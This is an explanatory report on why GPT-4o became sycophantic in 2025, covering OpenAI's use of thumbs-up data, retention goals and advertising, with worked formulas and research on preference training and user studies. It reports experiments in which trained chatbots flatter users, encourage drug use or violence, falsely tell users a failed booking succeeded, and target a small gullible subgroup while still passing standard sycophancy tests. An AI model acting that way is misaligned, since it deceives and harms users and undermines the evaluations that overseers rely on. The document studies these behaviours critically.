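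Futurism interpreted this as doubling down on user feedback even if it meant more sycophancy, which is a stronger claim than the published quotations support. According to the Journal, Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the method and could now benefit from the increase in use it produced. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. A spokeswoman said the company balanced that feedback with expert review, safety systems and testing, which let it make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". OpenAI gave no weights or test results that would let outsiders check this.

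The name "code red" is weak evidence of desperation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had used it before when it wanted staff to focus on one topic. The memo's contents and what executives did next matter more. According to the Journal, some employees wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, the model due that month, but executives overruled them.

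The newspaper described these decisions as part of a longer disagreement. Fidji Simo, a former Meta executive who led OpenAI's products, and Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wanted more resources for ChatGPT. Researchers prioritized artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could outthink people at almost any task. OpenAI denied that the two aims conflicted and said it planned to spread the benefits through wide use of its products.

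### Where the two accounts meet OpenAI's own

The employees' accounts mostly add detail to OpenAI's posts and contradict little in them. OpenAI had acknowledged that one of its reward signals was based on whether users liked an answer. The Journal's sources explain how OpenAI obtained such a signal for GPT-4o and why it kept using it. OpenAI had also written that it looked at "usage patterns" in A/B tests, without defining the term. The employees say that for HH, one of those patterns was whether users returned daily.

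OpenAI almost never mentioned company targets in its posts about the April update, so the main evidence comes from the memos and employees' statements. That evidence is fairly good. Turley himself described the growing importance of usage figures, and four people gave the Times the same account of his October message. But he sent that message six months after HH, so the 5 percent goal cannot have influenced the April launch. For April, the evidence that the company was interested in retention is the metric the product team was using by then.

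Neither newspaper reports that OpenAI used retention as a reward signal, and there is a practical reason it might not have. A reward has to score a particular answer, but whether someone returns the next day may depend on dozens of answers and on unrelated things like a deadline at work. It is therefore hard to tell which answers made a difference. A company could instead train a program to predict from a conversation whether the user will return, but nobody has reported that OpenAI did so. This fits what people who train models had told Lambert, that they did not think about retention at all.

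Despite their indifference, retention could still have shaped the model over several updates through staff decisions, even if no reward signal included it. When a training recipe produces a version that brings people back, managers release that version, and engineers have a reason to reuse the recipe. The Journal describes much the same sequence with user signals, which engineers kept because GPT-4o had done so well with users.

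### The dispute over motive

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company wanted to help users reach their goals, and that it tracked whether they returned because this showed that ChatGPT was useful. OpenAI had made the same argument in August 2025, when it wrote that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". It gave the example of its new agent, which could book a doctor's appointment without the user being in the app, and it began reminding users to take breaks during long sessions.

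OpenAI also argues in the post that if ChatGPT really helps people, they will want it to do more and will subscribe "for the long haul". A subscriber pays the same monthly price for one hour of conversation as for fifty, but every answer costs OpenAI money to compute, so an extra hour of idle chat reduces the profit on that subscriber. This is a strong argument against the claim that OpenAI wants people to talk to ChatGPT for as long as possible.

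The argument is less convincing about daily visits. People who use a service every day are probably less likely to cancel it, so daily use is valuable to the company even when longer use is not. Most users also pay nothing. ChatGPT had more than 50 million subscribers and nearly a billion weekly users in July 2026, according to a report by The Information that PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) summarized. That is about one subscriber for every twenty users. The rest are possible future customers, and OpenAI can only persuade them to subscribe if they keep coming back.

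OpenAI also needs a growing audience to raise money from investors, regardless of how much each user pays. By late 2025 it had made $1.4 trillion in commitments for data centers and chips, and the Journal wrote that it might be unable to pay for its computing contracts if competitors kept slowing its growth.

HH is the best evidence against treating return visits as proof of usefulness. Employees said it brought more people back each day, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days because of how it treated them. People may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they enjoy its company, and a return rate counts both. OpenAI seemed to accept part of this when it wrote that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It did not say what the new measures were or whether they could outweigh a good return rate.

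A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) called "healthy engagement" a "deceptive euphemism" for a more flattering and more addictive model, and claimed that OpenAI released the April update because it would raise daily return rates. The New York Times investigation does not establish that motive. It shows that managers knew the return rate was favorable and overrode an objection about flattery. They would have made the same decision whether they knew that users were coming back for the praise or wrongly took the return rate as a sign of a better product.

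### Advertising since 2026

OpenAI sold no advertising in ChatGPT in 2025, though its executives were becoming more open to the idea. Altman said he was "not totally against it", and in August Turley told The Verge that ads were possible if the company did them right, according to Digiday. The code red then delayed the project, which suggests that Altman considered ChatGPT's quality and popularity more urgent than advertising revenue, although a larger audience would also make the ads more valuable later.

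OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) set out the company's rules for advertisements, which would appear below answers, be clearly labeled and have no influence on what the model said. The rules also included the statement "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The company began testing advertisements in the United States on February 9.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, resigned the same day. She explained why in a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted. Hitzig accepted advertising in principle as a way to pay for free access, but she was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs thinking it had no hidden agenda. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but feared that later ones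 would not, because the business "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She argued that Facebook had dropped its early promises to users under the same pressure.

Hitzig also wrote that, according to reports, OpenAI was already trying to raise its daily user numbers, and that it was "likely" doing so by having the model flatter people more. She had worked at the company, but she based this claim on press reports and did not present it as something she had seen. The reports support the claim about daily users, at least as a company goal. The claim about flattery is her inference, and the published evidence doesn't justify a stronger word than "likely".

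OpenAI's executives have mostly defended advertising as a way to serve people who cannot pay. Friar made this case in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026), three weeks before Hitzig resigned. Altman made it in a dispute over Anthropic's television commercials, which mocked chatbots that put advertisements in personal conversations. According to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026), he called the commercials "clearly dishonest" and said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". Later in February, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI COO says ads will be ‘an iterative process’*, that the company had to get privacy and trust right. Hitzig had already granted that advertising can widen access, and none of these arguments addresses her point about daily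 users.

OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still choose models by how often people return. Someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every morning counts as a daily active user all week and gives OpenAI a chance to show an advertisement each day, even though they may spend less time than someone who has one long conversation on a Sunday and counts only on that day. CIPPIC, an internet-policy clinic at the University of Ottawa, noted another weakness, which is that the rules describe OpenAI's present approach but contain no commitment to maintain it.

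Hitzig proposed several ways to make such promises binding. One was a board of independent experts and users' representatives that would decide which conversation data OpenAI may use for advertising. Another was a surcharge on businesses that use AI to replace paid work, which would subsidize free access and reduce the need for ads. Neither would stop OpenAI from choosing models based on how well they retain users, unless the board also had authority over model releases.

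Advertising has grown quickly, reaching annualized revenue of $1 billion across more than 40 countries by the end of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about 4 percent of the $25 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2026, according to PYMNTS. Business customers already supplied 40 percent of revenue, and Friar expected their share to reach half by the end of the year. Advertising is therefore still a minor reason for OpenAI to want more daily users.

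Most advertisers now pay for clicks or bid for results such as sales, according to OpenAI, so they are not paying for the time users spend. In October, Osmundson (2026) described in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* how OpenAI's advertising system uses a language model to work out what a person wants from several turns of a conversation. A longer conversation can give that system more information, so length may still matter a little to advertisers.

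Figures on use in 2026 are mixed. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users, but seven months later than OpenAI had projected, and PYMNTS attributes the slower growth in the autumn of 2025 to competition and the backlash against GPT-5. In June 2026, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presented it as good news that people used the product more often the longer they had it. But the research firm Apptopia estimated that daily minutes per active user fell from 25.2 to 20.6 between early March and mid-May, according to Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress*. These findings could both be true if people made more visits but shorter ones, which a company that valued return visits above minutes would want. The decline is too short and has too many possible causes to show that OpenAI intended it.

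OpenAI's update of October 29, 2026, which was meant to reduce flattery, applied to the Free and Go plans, where OpenAI shows advertisements, and to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. The main models for Plus and Pro subscribers, who see no advertisements, did not change, according to Infobae. If advertising were pushing OpenAI toward flattery, as the simplest version of the critics' case holds, one would expect the company to reduce flattery last for the users who received this update. But the update also made answers about 12 percent shorter on OpenAI's health test, and shorter answers reduce the cost of serving people who pay little or nothing.

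## Why training on user approval can produce flattery

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on what users liked, and used users' behavior in A/B tests to help decide which version to release. These practices can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody at the company wants one. If users are slightly more likely to approve of a flattering answer than a candid one, training can turn that small difference into a large change in the model, and that model can then do better in A/B tests.

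### Turning choices into scores

A reward model uses the difference between two answers' scores to predict which one people will choose. Written out in full, the usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being the favorite, and A's chance rises as its lead grows.

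The developer fits the reward model by adjusting the scores until the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. In an invented example, 525 of 1,000 users choose a flattering answer and 475 choose a candid one. The best-fitting scores differ by the natural logarithm of those odds:

r(flattering) − r(candid) = ln(525 / 475) ≈ 0.1

In practice, a reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons between answers and then scores new ones. Like OpenAI's win rate, these scores do not separate a preference for praise from a preference for clear writing.

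### How training magnifies a small preference

Since a reward model's scores contain errors, a chatbot trained only to maximize them could end up writing strange answers that exploit those errors. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, so that training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for each answer have moved from the old model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

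The effect is easiest to see with only two possible answers. Let p be the probability that the trained model flatters and p₀ the probability that the starting model did. Training then maximizes

p·r(flattering) + (1 − p)·r(candid) − β[p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

At the best value of p, a tiny change in p no longer increases this total. Setting its derivative to zero and rearranging gives

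p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^((r(flattering) − r(candid))/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of flattery by the exponential of the reward difference divided by β. With a difference of 0.1 and a β of 0.05, the exponent is 2 and the odds rise about 7.4 times. A model that flattered users in 10 percent of its answers before training would do so in 45 percent afterward, even though the users in the example were almost evenly divided, at 52.5 percent to 47.5. If the developer halved β, the same users' choices would produce flattery in 86 percent of answers.

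Under the same formula, training would have cut flattery from 10 percent to 1.5 percent if users had preferred the candid answer by the same margin. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than correcting ones. The exponential weights high scores heavily, so a few gushing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even when agreeing answers score lower on average. The starting rate also matters, since a model that flatters in 0.1 percent of answers would reach only 0.7 percent after a 7.4-fold increase in the odds.

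Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers also tried generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A developer who looks only at the overall average could miss a substantial group of questions on which training makes the model worse.

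### When approval outweighs quality

The same formula shows how training responds as user approval gains weight relative to other reward signals. Suppose, in another invented example, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w

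flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer wins once approval carries more than half the weight. But the trained model does not switch from candor to flattery all at once at that point. If it starts out equally likely to give either answer, and β is again 0.05, the formula above gives these results:

| Weight of user approval | Flattering score minus candid score | Flattering answers after training |
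|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 0.2 percent |
| 0.2 | −0.18 | 3 percent |
| 0.4 | −0.06 | 23 percent |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 percent |
| 0.6 | +0.06 | 77 percent |

Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 makes flattery more than eight times as common, even though the candid answer still scores higher. Thumbs data could therefore have weakened OpenAI's primary reward, as the company says, without becoming the larger signal.

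### Choosing a flattering model in an A/B test

Selection can favor flattery even when no reward signal includes user approval. Suppose a company has trained four candidate models, and that 40 percent of users would return the next day in any case. Each model's usefulness and flattery add the following invented numbers of percentage points:

| Candidate | Usefulness | Flattery | Users who return the next day |
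|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 41.0 percent |
| B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 41.4 percent |
| C | 1.1 | 0.4 | 41.5 percent |
| D | 0.9 | 1.0 | 41.9 percent |

Candidate D wins the A/B test even though it is the least useful of the four. The company could first exclude every model with usefulness below 1.0, much as OpenAI's staff reportedly shortlisted candidates by intelligence and safety before testing them on users. That would remove D, but C would then win, and C is less useful and more flattering than B.

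Chai Research, whose app lets people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, has shown with real users that a company can select chatbot answers for user retention. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a small reward model to predict how users would react to an answer. They had the unchanged chatbot write four answers each time and showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. They compared groups of at least 10,000 new users over 30 days with a group that had no reward model.

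| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6 percent | +12.1 percent |
| The user does not ask for a different answer | +3.6 percent | +24.7 percent |
| Both | +16.8 percent | +30.3 percent |

These are relative changes, so a rise of 30 percent could mean going from 10 users in 100 to 13. The margin of error on the retention figures was about 4.5 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The reward that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least.

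The experiment also shows how to train for retention without knowing which answer made someone return the next day. Chai rewarded events that came right after an answer, and this raised retention. However, Irvine and colleagues did not measure flattery, and livelier writing may have caused the whole increase. Their paper is a company preprint that is still missing a few numbers, though none from the retention results.

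A company that wants to retain users can have a reason to train on their approval, even if it never uses retention itself as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained on users' "love" reactions, which its developers chose as the primary reward partly because these reactions correlated with long-term retention. That correlation does not prove that earning more love reactions makes people return. Across ten past updates, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of love reactions in actual use. The developers warned that the signal alone would put too much weight on positive tone, and they recommended separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

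### What people's choices reward

This explanation holds only if people tend to choose flattering answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this tendency in data that Anthropic had used for training. In each of the 15,000 pairs of answers they studied, paid crowd-workers had chosen the more helpful one. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

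Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage. But 6 points is more than twice the 2.5-point lean that raised the odds of flattery 7.4 times in the example above.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, an earlier version of its chatbot. They wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared polished answers that endorsed the misconception with truthful ones. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45 percent of the time. Much of the apparent preference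 for false answers was therefore probably due to their being fuller, and a developer can train a chatbot to give full answers that are also true.

Using this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers generated up to 32 answers and picked the one with the highest score, the chatbot repeated users' mistakes less often. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the chatbot repeated them more often, and its feedback on users' writing depended more on whether they had said they liked the text. The chatbot was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must also have contributed.

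More recent work suggests that what people reward depends on who they are and what they are talking about. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study for Meta, which develops its own language models, examined three datasets of human choices between answers. It measured how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data and 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, the website now called LM Arena, where OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before its launch. It was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and people often favored agreement when the user was right.

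The Arena votes look worse when the user was wrong. When someone made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The Arena margin also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. Optimizing for Arena votes is therefore risky for a company that wants to avoid sycophancy, because voters seem to reward agreement most in some of the conversations where it can do the most harm.

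Paid crowd-workers favored agreeable answers at least as much as the Arena's volunteers did, so replacing users with paid raters might not solve the problem. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters reward agreement because it seems kind, and others because they share the user's mistaken belief. Experts know more about their own field, but they could still do either. OpenAI's expert testers did notice that the April update felt wrong, but a group of testers with similar tastes could also approve a model that suits them and few others.

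### Training on simulated thumbs data

The experiment closest to OpenAI's use of thumbs data was published five months before the April update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Another language model played the users and rated the answers. The researchers trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated the process several times. Their training method was designed for single answers marked good or bad, as thumbs data are.

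Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In simulated therapy conversations, users who wanted to use drugs or commit violence rated encouragement highly, and the chatbot began to encourage them. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so after training the chatbot told them the booking had gone through.

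Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The trained chatbot still gave those users harmful encouragement, while answering nearly everyone else appropriately. It distinguished the two groups by details in the conversation, such as a description of the user as gullible. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. Good results in OpenAI's offline evaluations would therefore have been weak evidence about how the model treated its most vulnerable users, even if they had included a general sycophancy test.

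ChatGPT's memory could supply similar details about a user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. This gives some support to OpenAI's observation that memory can make sycophancy worse, but the study did not measure how much memory contributed in April.

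The obvious safeguards worked poorly in Williams's experiment. Harmful behavior persisted in the therapy setting even when ordinary safety examples made up to 75 percent of the training data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this ended the false confirmations, but the chatbot started to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

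The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would. Approval was the only reward in the main experiments, whereas OpenAI combined it with signals for correctness and safety. The results are good evidence that training can teach a model to identify and exploit a small group of users who reward harmful answers, but much weaker evidence that this happened in ChatGPT.

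### Flattery from other parts of training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that developers' choice of training examples may deserve more of the blame for sycophancy than users' tastes. They studied three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training, and ran three tests of sycophancy on each model, for nine comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would have after training on preferences. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it unchanged or lower in the other five.

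Sycophancy may also have more than one origin. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models with no post-training already moved toward an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without giving a reason. Every model with post-training gave in to such objections more often than the base model it came from. Earlier studies may have disagreed about where sycophancy begins because some measured how models respond to suggested answers and others measured how they respond to objections.

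These findings make it unlikely that user approval is the only source of sycophancy in chatbots. They are less relevant to why GPT-4o became so much more sycophantic in April 2025, since it was already a finished product and OpenAI was comparing one update with the next. The models in both studies were also small, and none had been trained on clicks from users of a mass-market chatbot.

Training a model to sound warm can have a similar effect without any user ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, on 1,617 real conversations in which the chatbot's answers had been rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. On questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, warmth training raised the error rate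 by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and nearly 12 when the user expressed sadness.

Two of the models also went through the same training with cold, direct answers. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so fine-tuning itself was probably not the cause. All five warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as before, and nearly all did as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company that relied on those tests would have seen little sign of the problem. The study appeared in Nature the following year under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

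*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) challenges the finding with an experiment on prompts. Instructions to be warm lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a mathematics test from 91.5 to 84.6 percent but raised a Llama model's from 39.0 to 64.6 percent, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it reason. The same instructions halved the Llama model's score on medical questions, so the harm from warmth evidently depends on the model and the task. The rebuttal is only partial, because Ibrahim and colleagues had found that prompts produced weaker and less consistent effects than training.

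The March version of GPT-4o flattered users before OpenAI introduced the new thumbs reward. Warmth training is one possible explanation, since OpenAI's GPT-4o updates focused on personality. OpenAI has not said what examples it used in the March update, and nothing published confirms this explanation.

### Applying the experiments to GPT-4o

OpenAI has not disclosed the scores, the weights or the value of β for the April update, so nobody outside the company can put real numbers into these formulas. In the invented example of reward mixing, the same user ratings led to flattery in 3 percent or 77 percent of answers, depending only on the weight. The fact that OpenAI used thumbs data is therefore weak evidence of how much flattery the data caused.

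Most of the training experiments also change one thing at a time in a small model, while OpenAI changed several at once in a large one. The warmth study did fine-tune GPT-4o, but on examples that researchers wrote, so it does not show how the model responds to OpenAI's rewards. The experiments make the company's explanation credible because they show that each step in it can happen, but they cannot show that the explanation is complete.

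### Changing the feedback signal

User feedback also exposes real failures, which developers could miss if they discarded it altogether. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback in conversations followed an unsatisfying answer. Training on that feedback improved a model's results on MTBench, a common test of chatbots, but not on a harder test.

Chai's data suggest that identifying poorly rated answers is more useful than identifying top-rated ones. Conversations became 9.8 percent longer when its reward model predicted whether an answer would get at least three stars out of four, but only 1.2 percent longer, well within the margin of error, when it predicted whether an answer would get four. Conversation length is a poor measure of quality, but the result fits OpenAI's defense of thumbs-down ratings.

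Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.1 would cancel the flattering answer's reward advantage, so training would leave the odds unchanged. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the rest of the model's behavior as little as possible. To apply it, a developer must reliably detect both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees, which is hard when agreement is only implied. The model could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers did not test their version in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

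Developers could also change who gives the ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users always do when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Independent raters would not have the same stake in being right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of raters and rebalancing the data so that it does not favor agreement too often when the user needs correcting.

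Using an automated judge to rate responses also has risks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a judge that rewarded values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with a judge instructed to play those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

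A more ambitious proposal is to ask people for their judgment later. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job may like an encouraging answer today and regret following it six months later. *RLHS* (2025) describes hindsight simulation, in which a model generates the likely consequences of an answer and raters see them before rating it. Training on these ratings served users' interests better than training on immediate ratings, both in three tasks where a chatbot acted as a consultant and in experiments with people. Users also remained highly satisfied.

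The method depends on how well the model can predict consequences, which is easier for a purchase than for a marriage. According to the paper, complex situations will need more elaborate simulations. Asking real users weeks later would make predictions unnecessary, but many would not reply, and those who had stopped using ChatGPT after bad advice would be the hardest to reach.

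## Studies of how users respond to flattering chatbots

Users' approval is a riskier guide for OpenAI if people like flattery and it does them no good. Researchers have studied both questions using experiments, surveys and records of real conversations. The experiments give fairly good evidence that people rate a supportive chatbot above a critical one. The evidence that they return to it is much weaker, and findings differ on how much harm flattery does.

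### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other forum users had ruled against the person asking, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that took one of those two approaches.

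Participants then gave ratings on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who got the endorsement:

| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
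| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People thus gave higher ratings to the answers that left them less willing to apologize. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, only 50 percent of those who had been endorsed apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had received disapproval. A company that compared the two versions on rated quality alone would have chosen the endorsing one and missed this drawback.

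A warmer, more human-sounding style did not change how right participants felt they were or how much they wanted to make amends, so choosing a different preset personality for ChatGPT may offer little protection. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI did not help either. They often called the chatbot that sided with them "objective" or "fair".

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared endorsement only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because they had found that people often read them as mild support. The results therefore can't show whether endorsement made people more stubborn or disapproval made them more contrite. In the third experiment, the researchers also couldn't check who had been at fault, so a participant who didn't want to apologize may have been right. The October 2025 preprint concluded that "anyone" can be susceptible,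 but the published version says "almost anyone".

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Cheng and Lee, reports a later experiment that did use a neutral chatbot. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make the 1,099 participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. The two studies measured different things, so this is not a failed replication, but it does suggest that part of the effect in *Science* came from the disapproving chatbot.

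### Three or four weeks of conversation

People use ChatGPT repeatedly, which a single laboratory conversation can't reproduce, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Every other day, three groups of participants discussed a personal matter with a chatbot, which agreed with one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. A fourth group had no chatbot.

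People felt most understood by the agreeing chatbot, and the feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, its users were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. But they didn't feel better understood by other people, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Both groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

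Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Here d was 0.20, a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the agreeing group about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The researchers had labeled the measure exploratory before they began. Because so many people use chatbots, the effect would be worth taking seriously if other trials also found it, but one trial is not enough to establish it.

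In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly with all three chatbots, which were unlabeled, and picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The agreeing chatbot won 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with a third under an even split, though nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other two. People who picked it said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave objective advice. OpenAI collects similar side-by-side preferences, and this result is another reason for caution about them, because the agreeing chatbot won on how the conversation felt.

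In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied a related trait, which they call relationship-seeking, over four weeks. It includes humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. A model could do all of this while disagreeing with the user, so the results apply to flattery only indirectly. They may apply more directly to the attachment that some users later expressed to GPT-4o.

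The researchers changed the trait inside the model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, by finding a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking. This direction is called a steering vector. While the model wrote its answers, they added a multiple of it:

new activity = old activity + λ × steering vector

The model was very warm and personal at λ = 1, cold and formal at λ = −1, and behaved normally at λ = 0. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for short conversations every weekday. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

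In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings fell slightly for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, but they were about 6 points sadder when conversations with those versions ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. After four weeks, their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who had talked to the relationship-avoiding versions.

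This is some of the best evidence that users' first impressions of a chatbot are a poor guide to its lasting value. A company that compared these models on one conversation each, as side-by-side preference tests do, would overestimate how much people would enjoy the warm ones a month later.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals who came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. They found this pattern in 23 percent of participants, but ordinary ups and downs in people's answers would put some of them in this group whatever the chatbot did. The difference between the randomized groups is more informative. The pattern was roughly 4 percentage points more common among people who got a relationship-seeking version than among those who got a relationship-avoiding one.

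To measure attachment by behavior, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44 percent did. The odds were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions, but warm and cold versions did not differ clearly overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

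### When flattery puts people off

In this trial, engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth level of λ = 0.5 and fell at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like their Llama at a λ of about 0.3, so companies may already be close to the level that people like best.

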